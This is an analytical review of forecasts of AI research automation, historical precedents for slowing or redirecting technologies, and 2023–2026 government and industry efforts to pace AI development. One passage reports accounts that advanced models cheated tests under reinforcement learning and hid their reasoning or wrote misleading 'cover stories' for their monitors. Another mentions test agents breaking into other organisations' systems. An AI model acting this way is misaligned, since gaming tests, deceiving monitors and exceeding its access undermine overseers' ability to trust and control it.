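Surveys collect predicted dates but few of the reasons behind them. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier developers, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes each and covered how AI would speed up AI research, whether to expect an intelligence explosion, which milestones would reveal one, whether companies would release such systems, and what the risks and remedies were.

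Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then gradually takes over research. They disagreed about what comes next. Researchers at frontier developers mostly saw a clear route through steady improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 interviews included some technical scepticism about explosive growth. Many expected choosing good ideas to be harder for AI than carrying them out.

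The two camps explained their disagreement differently. People at the companies said they had watched one sceptical argument after another fail. Academics pointed out that companies have investors to impress, and one said that anyone who raises the subject at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Both explanations may be true, so it is hard to know whose opinion deserves more weight.

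Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 took part. They recruited ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations, and seven because they had published on related subjects. The results show the range of opinion among people interested in the question, but they are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think.

Two of the interviewees' expectations can now be checked. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that could do AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal and a fifth expected a public release. Anthropic and OpenAI now hold back their strongest models, though they sell others that help with research. One researcher at a frontier developer guessed that a 40-hour time horizon was five doublings away, with each doubling taking four months, which would have meant reaching it in spring 2027. METR reported roughly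 that horizon earlier, in November 2026.

### Dating a threshold

Forecasters have to decide what level of any of these trends is enough for automated research before they can turn it into a date, and that decision has been mostly guesswork. Kokotajlo used to think AI would need an 80% time horizon of three years to automate coding, but he lowered this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. With a doubling time of four months, this change alone brings the date forward by more than six months. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to automated coding, or whether any finite one does.

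They have since tried other measures, including how much AI speeds up programmers and what share of Anthropic's tasks it completes. The simpler extrapolations in their November update mostly put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Several of these extrapolations rely on the same company's figures and on METR's reading of them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

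Correctly predicting when AI research will be automated would not settle whether an intelligence explosion follows. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that full automation will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A twofold speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of compute for experiments would limit progress immediately, but a shortage could still do so later, when AI labour is far more plentiful.

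Forecasters can ask conditional questions instead. In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how much progress would accelerate if AI reached various levels of ability. Such answers would be more useful to a government than a date alone, but nobody can score them until AI reaches those levels. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

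Nobody has a tested method for predicting when AI progress will reach the threshold of self-sustaining acceleration. The nearest method deals with much smaller thresholds. In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues tried to predict when language models would acquire an ability that current models lacked. They gave small models extra training on the task, which made the ability appear earlier, and measured how much earlier it appeared as they increased the training. By extrapolating back to no extra training, they could in some cases predict the ability in models trained with up to four times as much compute. If developers quadrupled their training compute every year, this method would give about a year's warning, and only for abilities that already had a test.

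## Technologies that were slowed, stopped or redirected

Nobody can reliably forecast when AI progress will start to sustain itself, so people who want to slow it may have to act before they can prove that they need to. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, disputes the common belief that slowing a technology would be radical and unheard of. She lists valuable technologies that people have held back, including genetic engineering, nuclear energy, fracking and recreational drugs. She also thinks economic incentives are weaker than people suppose. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

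### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. A microbiologist phoned him to object, fearing that the virus's genes could end up in bacteria that live in the human gut (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Gene splicing soon became much easier, and in mid-1974 Berg and other American scientists called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments.

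Many colleagues disliked the idea of a moratorium, but it "was universally observed", according to Berg (2004) in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*. It lasted until February 1975, when about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume the work under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of the research, then issued guidelines. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that every institution with NIH funding must follow the guidelines and that companies without NIH funding have complied voluntarily.

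Berg credited the success to scientists raising the alarm themselves and settling the matter before a permanent opposition could form. He doubted that the same approach would work where economic self-interest or deep moral disagreement was involved, both of which are common in AI. Even the 1975 agreement did not end the dispute, and Fredrickson described another five years of hearings, bills and attempts to get courts to forbid the research.

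The danger of recombinant DNA research turned out to be greatly overstated. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) argues that local regulations around Boston even enabled the commercial biotechnology industry there. The pause shows that researchers will sometimes stop work on suspicion alone, but it lasted only about seven months and they expected to start again, so it is weak evidence about a halt lasting years.

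### Human cloning and germline editing

The restraint on human cloning has lasted much longer. Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep. Karpf recalls in *The myth of technological inevitability* that *WIRED* magazine then spent five years telling readers that human cloning was the future and that they should get used to it. Nobody is known to have cloned a person. Dozens of countries ban human cloning, but the United States has no federal ban, and the 2005 United Nations declaration against it is not binding.

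Law is probably only part of the reason no one is known to have cloned a human. The Scottish team that cloned Dolly the sheep got one live lamb from 277 reconstructed eggs, so an attempt on humans would mean many failed pregnancies and would ruin the reputation of whoever tried it. Few people want a clone, and those who want a child usually have other ways to have one.

Germline editing makes changes to an embryo's genes that later generations inherit. When the gene-editing tool CRISPR made this practical, scientists called for a voluntary ban. Some of them had led the call for a moratorium in the 1970s, and they presented Asilomar as the start of the same discussion, according to *Trust in Science*.

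The voluntary ban did not stop the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui, who worked with a small team. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, but only after the births.

But others did not rush to follow him. Grace finds it notable that countries have held back without any explicit agreement, even though editing might make them more competitive. A country that raced ahead would have gained almost nothing by now, however, because an edited child takes twenty years to grow up and couples can already avoid many inherited diseases by screening embryos.

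### Nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine countries have them. More than thirty countries have pursued or considered nuclear weapons, and most gave up. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, bars all but five members from having nuclear weapons. International inspectors account for uranium and plutonium, and exporting countries restrict sales of nuclear equipment. The United States also protected allies that might otherwise have built their own bombs, and put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan when they tried. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. While under inspection, Iraq ran a secret programme that was discovered only after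 it lost the 1991 Gulf War.

Efforts to limit who has nuclear weapons have an impressive record, but nobody delayed the first bomb, which came less than seven years after the discovery of fission, or stopped the arms race that followed. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control atomic energy. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers mostly treat the plan as a warning, because rivals are unlikely to accept a proposal that locks in one country's lead. The review also finds that very ambitious proposals were briefly politically possible in that period.

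Non-proliferation is an encouraging example for people who worry mainly about a second or tenth superintelligence, but much less so for those who worry about the first.

### Biological weapons and the Soviet programme

President Nixon ended America's biological weapons programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons, came into force in 1975. Imperiale and Casadevall report that the convention has 188 member states and that there is no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent since it came into force. The convention has no provisions for verification, partly because biological weapons programmes are hard to identify.

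The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and broke it from the start. It employed tens of thousands of people in a weapons programme, much of which it hid inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments could not prove otherwise. The programme's scale became clear only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

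The Biological Weapons Convention's record looks good on attacks but poor on weapons programmes. The record on programmes matters more for superintelligence, since developing superintelligence could itself be the dangerous step. The absence of attacks is also partly due to the risk that biological weapons will infect the attacker's own side. Nixon could give them up with little sacrifice because the United States had nuclear weapons.

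### Restraint where the gains were large

A fair criticism of Grace's list is that people gave up little in many of these cases. Grace's group, AI Impacts, has looked specifically for cases where they gave up more. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects examples in which somebody could have expected substantial value from a technology but held back because it might harm others.

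The group has studied three in depth, which AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* compares:

- Geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for a thousandth of that cost. Opposition from scientists and activists has prevented most of the research.
- Many countries have blocked nuclear power or made it very expensive. Safety rules raised American construction costs about tenfold.
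- Researchers could have tested covid vaccines by deliberately infecting volunteers, which might have brought the vaccines forward by more than a month. The first such trial came only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

Restricting the use of nuclear power also slowed its development. Companies that built fewer reactors learned less about building them cheaply, so nuclear power stayed uncompetitive. Restricting use may slow AI development less, because companies can use a model in their own research without selling it.

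AI Impacts itself raises the biggest doubt, which is whether developers would have received this value. A drug company, for example, doesn't collect the benefit of ending a pandemic a month early. AI Impacts expects AI's value to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, which would make the temptation to develop it stronger.

Other critics argue that no past case combined all of AI's difficulties: a danger that many people consider hypothetical, a large economic cost of stopping, and a need for fast global coordination. This seems true of the cases here, although a slowdown that left today's models in use would cost far less than one that withdrew them.

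Another fear is that a long ban would require a global police state, because research could move to permissive countries and better algorithms could eventually make powerful AI possible on a home computer. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that such fears have not come true for other technologies, and that regulating one industry doesn't stop progress in the rest. These points are more reassuring about a delay of a few years than about a permanent ban.

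### Speeding up protection

People can also try to change the order in which technologies arrive. Nick Bostrom proposed this in 2002 under the name differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

Suppose a dangerous capability is eight years away and the protection against it is ten years away, which leaves people exposed for two years. They can close the gap without stopping any research, by making the protective research 25% faster or the dangerous research 20% slower.

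Protective research often helps dangerous research too. If the extra protective work also made the dangerous work 10% faster, the danger would arrive after about 7.3 years, and people would still be exposed for almost nine months. This problem is familiar in AI. Safety researchers helped develop training on human feedback to make models do what people want, and the technique then helped turn language models into popular products.

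Technological determinists deny that anyone can choose the order in which technologies are developed. Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, takes this position in an essay called "The future of AI is already written". Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that differential development is achievable, and even Bostrom's completion conjecture allows for it.

### Evidence that policy changes what people invent

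The clearest example of redirection is the replacement of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. The chemical company DuPont looked for substitutes but largely stopped around 1980, when further American restrictions looked unlikely. In 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs and later phased them out. The economist Eugenie Dugoua found that patents and scientific papers on substitutes rose sharply after the agreement, compared with those on similar chemicals. Governments therefore acted without waiting for substitutes to be ready.

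The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out and paid poorer countries to comply. Cheating still caused emissions of one banned CFC to rise after 2012, and scientists used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the cheating became public.

Solar power is an example of a technology that was sped up. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik broke down the roughly 97% fall in solar module costs between 1980 and 2012 into its engineering causes. They attributed about 60% of the decline to policies that enlarged the market, such as Germany's guaranteed prices for solar electricity. Such a breakdown is more informative than a cost trend alone, but it depends on judgements about what caused each improvement.

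Prices also redirect invention, but more modestly. Philippe Aghion and colleagues studied patents in the car industry and found that a 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more patents on clean technology, such as electric engines, and about 6% fewer on combustion engines. Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre estimated that the European Union's carbon market raised low-carbon patenting by up to 10% among the companies it covered. Because it covered few of the inventors, it raised total low-carbon patenting in Europe by only about 1%.

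An effect of this size would hardly change the date of superintelligence, though it could matter for safety research, which starts from a small base. Much stronger measures, like the limits on CFCs, can have larger effects. But those limits worked on companies that could sell other refrigerants instead, whereas a company whose purpose is to build superintelligence has no such alternative.

### Korinek and Stiglitz on steering

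The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have analysed which direction technology should take, given its effects on workers. If a government could redistribute income at no cost, it should favour whatever technology produces the most and compensate the people who lose out. Real governments can't redistribute at no cost, so it may be better to favour technology that keeps wages up, even if it produces somewhat less.

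A model in a 2021 draft by Korinek and Stiglitz shows the trade-off. Machines do a share A of all tasks and people do the rest. With capital K and labour L, output is (K/A)^A × (L/(1 − A))^(1 − A), of which owners of capital receive the share A and workers the share 1 − A. If capital is 40% of the economy's resources and labour 60%, companies left to themselves automate 40% of tasks, which maximises output. Setting that output at 100 gives:

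| Tasks automated | Output | Workers' income | Owners' income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 30% | 98 | 69 | 29 |
| 20% | 91 | 73 | 18 |
| 10% | 80 | 72 | 8 |

Cutting automation from 40% to 30% reduces output by only 2% and raises workers' income by 14%, but cutting it from 20% to 10% leaves everyone worse off.

The main result of *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) is that as technology makes labour less valuable, the benefits of steering it rise at first but decline beyond a critical threshold, and the best policy shifts towards redistribution. This is probably because steering helps most when workers are under pressure but still earn most of their income from work. Once wages are tiny, raising them a little achieves less than sharing the machines' output. Steering would then focus on human well-being instead of productivity.

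In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek concludes that governments should favour AI that assists workers for now, for instance by taxing labour less, and use the time to build institutions for an economy with little work. When this advice should change depends on a threshold in the value of labour, which could come years before or after a threshold in the speed of AI progress. The analysis also assumes a planner who can choose the technology, so it addresses what people should want from control over AI's direction but not whether they have that control.

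### Testing AI against the successes

The cases where restraint or redirection worked tend to share four conditions: there were few actors, others could see the inputs, going ahead offered only a modest private gain, and acceptable substitutes existed.

| Case | Few actors | Visible inputs | Private gain | Substitutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Fairly few laboratories | No | Small at first | Safer experiments |
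| Cloning and germline editing | No | No | Small | Fertility treatment, embryo screening |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Large for some states | An ally's protection |
| Biological weapons | Yes | No | Small for nuclear powers | Nuclear weapons |
| CFCs | Yes | Yes | Modest | New chemicals |
| Superintelligence | Yes, for now | Partly | Very large | For many uses |

No case needed all four. Cloning is easy to hide, but hardly anyone wants to do it. Some states badly wanted nuclear weapons, but enrichment plants and reactors are hard to conceal. Because the expected gain from superintelligence is so large, restraint would probably have to depend on there being few developers and visible inputs, as it did for nuclear weapons.

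Only a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, can train the most capable models. This makes control easier, but even a few actors can race. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) adds that a mutual pause holds only while each country could still respond in time if it discovered that the other was secretly advancing.

The AI chip is the closest equivalent to uranium among the inputs to AI development. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a regime that tracks chip production and gathers large clusters of chips into monitored data centres. However, the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has changed little since 1945. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 400 in five years. AI Impacts points out that a data centre training an AI may also be hard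 to tell apart from one updating a search engine.

Restricting research on algorithms would slow the fall in the number of chips needed to develop advanced AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites as a precedent the American "born secret" doctrine, which classifies information about nuclear weapons design by default. But ideas about algorithms are easier to hide than chips, so a country could secretly violate an agreement to restrict research, as the Soviet Union did when it developed biological weapons through Biopreparat despite having joined the treaty banning them.

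Private gain is the factor that least favors restraint of AI, because developers expect enormous profits and governments expect military power. Grace replies, much as Aguirre does, that a machine likely to destroy its makers has no value to them, but this argument would deter only developers who believe in the danger.

Substitutes are more promising. Existing models and specialised systems could provide many of the benefits people hope for, such as new medicines, and *The Closing Window* would let people keep using existing models. Neither can replace a decisive lead over a rival. For a state that mainly fears falling behind, the closest substitute would be good evidence that the rival had stopped too.

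AI may also leave less room for failure. Nuclear non-proliferation counts as a success even though four more countries acquired nuclear weapons, and He Jiankui's defection led to the birth of three gene-edited children. AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case regulating AI as successfully as nuclear power would not be enough. Anyone who wants only a delay can tolerate more defections, provided the defectors are well behind.

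### The limits of historical cases

Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, and five past cases cover at most five of them, so many explanations fit these cases equally well. Each case also had distinctive features that the table leaves out, such as the biologists' fear that outsiders would regulate them.

People also choose the cases with hindsight. Someone who looks for restraint will find the technologies that people held back and may overlook failed attempts. Successes may be missing too, because an invention that somebody quietly abandoned leaves little trace. Some apparent restraint may just be lack of interest, and Grace herself wonders whether certain weapons "just aren't useful". AI Impacts has still not investigated some of the cases on its list *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, including CFCs, human genetic engineering and weapons.

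The largest difference between AI and these earlier technologies is that AI can contribute to its own development. The biologists who paused experiments in 1974 could resume them later from where they had stopped. AI systems that stayed in use during a pause could help people find more efficient algorithms, so the pause might become harder to enforce the longer it lasted. They could also help with safety research and inspections, and no historical case shows which effect would be larger.

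## Attempts since 2023 to slow or steer AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter in which it asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter resembled the biologists' appeal of 1974. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company announced a pause. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, which it later said outperformed GPT-4 on most tests. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company in July.

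In April 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. He criticised the open letter calling for a pause, however, and OpenAI had probably not planned to start training so soon anyway, in which case the letter did not delay the model.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much about the risks from them. That is a fair point about technical research, but governments could have used six months to start work on rules and inspections, which can be studied without a strong model.

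The same institute published a shorter statement in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Microsoft announced its superintelligence team two weeks later.

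Polls since the first letter have found public support for slowing down. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov found that 69% of American adults supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, though the question mentioned the letter's warning, which may have raised the figure. In the institute's own poll of 2,000 American adults in 2025, 64% said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) mentions a December 2026 poll which found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown. People can support a slowdown in a poll without giving anything up, however, so these results don't show how much they would sacrifice for one.

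### The American government steps in

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a framework, which it described as voluntary, under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. Just Security points out that the president could not have imposed licensing without a new law or an existing statute that allowed it, and the order invoked no such statute.

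On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter under export control rules, requiring the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 altogether, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Presumably it had no reliable way to tell which users were American.

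The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce. The models had been unavailable for 19 days.

OpenAI then confirmed on 26 June that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a small number of organisations that the government had vetted. It had not originally planned any restriction, according to a Politico report cited by PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. The risk-analysis company RANE (2026) reports that OpenAI cooperated but objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default".

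Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the government now has a licensing system in practice, although the June order disclaims one. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) and the left-leaning Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, reach the same conclusion, although the two rarely agree. Officials reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it.

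The government therefore has more control over releases than most people would have guessed in May. It isn't clear how well it uses that control. S&P Global (2026) reports that a senior Commerce official told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the June controls beforehand, and that the law didn't require them to. According to the Cato Institute, Anthropic said that officials had helped test the model and assured the company it was safe, and that the later justification rested on verbal evidence. RANE worries that such restrictions will slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals.

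None of this prohibited anyone from training a model. But the June letter could have slowed development because it covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and researchers at a company where AI writes most of the code work more slowly without access to the best models. The effect was probably small over 19 days, but similar controls lasting a year could delay the next model as well as the sale of the current one.

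### Withheld models that keep working

Companies have also chosen to hold back models. In August OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in the same month that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. On 1 September OpenAI announced that it would soon release Astra broadly. It confirmed that the model had reached the "critical" cyber threshold and at first limited the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

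OpenAI changed when the public got Astra and which of its abilities most people could use, but delaying a release does not by itself slow research.

Withholding a model could even speed up development. Chips that would have served customers can run experiments instead, and the model can help with research, as Anthropic's "Model 2" does. The company loses revenue, but with plenty of cash it can tolerate that for some time.

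Mills reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Some thought the control problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

One of the employees' reasons was that reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models are better at passing by cheating. Sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Several employees feared that executives would put profit first.

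Mills's sources were anonymous, some were outside the two companies, and two dozen people out of thousands may not be typical. But in September, Fortune (2026) reported a similar account from Marks, a departing Anthropic researcher, who said that more senior employees were more worried. Marks thought the companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

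OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so harmed its own interests. Anthropic's point about internal models is correct. The agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 did so during tests, before any customer had used them. This weakens the case for treating a withheld release as a safety measure.

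### What happens when a company meets its own threshold

The large developers have written policies for what they will do if AI starts to speed up AI research. The OpenAI and Google policies below date from 2025.

| Company | Threshold for automated research | Promised response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | AI doubles the pace at which capabilities improve | Assess the risk and publish the reasoning |
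| OpenAI | A superhuman AI researcher, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | AI speeds up progress substantially, or can do the work of any Google team that improves AI at similar cost | Tighter security, and a safety case before large-scale use, including inside Google |

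OpenAI promises the strongest response but sets the highest threshold. METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before, which would have met Anthropic's threshold but is far below the fivefold speed-up that OpenAI's requires.

In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, and on 10 November it said it had done so. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as saying that it relied on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner says both statements can be true because one concerns a single model and the other the company's whole research effort.

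Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. In 2023 the company had promised to pause training if its models became too capable for its safety measures. It dropped that promise in February 2026, in the third version of its policy, and said it would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Otherwise its main duty is to analyse the risks and publish the results. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary and has revised it often. New versions took effect on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026.

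The change has some merit, because a company that pauses alone mostly hands the lead to a rival, and a promise it expects to break is worth little. But a threshold that only triggers a report informs outsiders without delaying development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as saying that it will let in outside evaluators even if its rivals don't, but will slow down only with the rest of the industry. He also reads it as warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement.

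A dispute in early 2026 shows the pressure on a company that holds out alone. Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. Anthropic's refusal changed which company supplied the government, and perhaps some of the terms, but did not stop the government from getting models.

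### Calls to slow down together

In his September essay, Amodei became the first head of a leading AI company to propose a detailed plan for slowing down the whole industry. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that the United States seek coordination with China. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He noted that some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult and would need government support.

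Altman and Musk responded favourably to Amodei's proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to letting the industry regulate itself, though not to slowing down, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei made the proposal. A leader has an interest in a rule that keeps everyone in their current places, which gives rivals a reason to distrust the proposal but does not make the danger any less real.

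On 29 September the Trump administration and six companies signed an accord on superintelligence, alongside another executive order. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised it as a way to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. The companies must hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have January dates for control standards and board reviews. These measures may make development safer, but they don't set its pace.

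Anthropic went a little further on 30 November. After training each model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that AI will go through six more generations between the start of full recursive self-improvement and a critical level of capability. A 14-day wait for each generation would total 12 weeks.

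Even that overstates the delay, because the previous model can keep working during each wait. If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the old one does, 14 days of work with the old model achieve as much as 9.3 days with the new one. The company loses under five days each time, or four weeks over six generations. Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei wants the law to require waits of 60 to 90 days. By the same calculation, that would delay AI by four to six months. The wait also gives people time to examine each model before it helps build the next, which may be worth more than the delay.

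Delaying Anthropic's next big training run from November to January is probably the larger concession for now. Investors did not seem to mind. Parekh reports that the company's shares were up about 8% on the morning of the announcement, although the rise may have had other causes.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree not to train models below a certain "perplexity" until people are better at understanding and monitoring AI. Perplexity is another way of expressing training loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose between eight equally likely ones, so a lower perplexity means a better model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, credits OpenAI for also publishing its own perplexity figures, which help its competitors.

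Perplexity misses much of what makes recent models capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Anthropic replied to OpenAI that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

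In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much a perplexity limit could slow AI progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). At that rate, a year's progress would take about 23 months. Ivanov treats this as the largest slowdown a limit could cause, because developers would put more effort into whatever the limit didn't cover. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models.

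*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) argues that such a limit would be good but weaker than other proposals. One of its objections is that developers could game the limit, since a model can be bad at predicting some unimportant feature of text and still be extremely capable. No developers have agreed on such a limit so far.

### Moonshot makes a model worse at hacking

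The Chinese company Moonshot provides a clearer case of changing the kind of AI being developed. It removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%.

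The removal raised the new Kimi model's failure rate on the test from 9.5% to 19%. Without it, the model would have scored 57.5 percentage points higher than its predecessor, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the gain. The new model is still much better at hacking than the old one, probably because hacking draws on general programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

Removing the material before training is especially useful for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot watch how people use it or take it back. Moonshot published the weights in November, so others can now try to train the missing skills back in. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that small models trained without material on biological threats resisted substantial later training on it. But the models could still use such material if it was in the prompt, and hacking may be easier to relearn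 than knowledge of biological threats.

Moonshot made this choice in a competitive market and still had one of the best open-weight models, so a company can give up part of a dangerous ability and keep competing. The choice affected the model's abilities but had no obvious effect on when superintelligence might arrive.

### Proposals in Congress and Britain

*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September, senators expected no progress on any of the AI bills before them, including Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence. By early December there were three more detailed proposals. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

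| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
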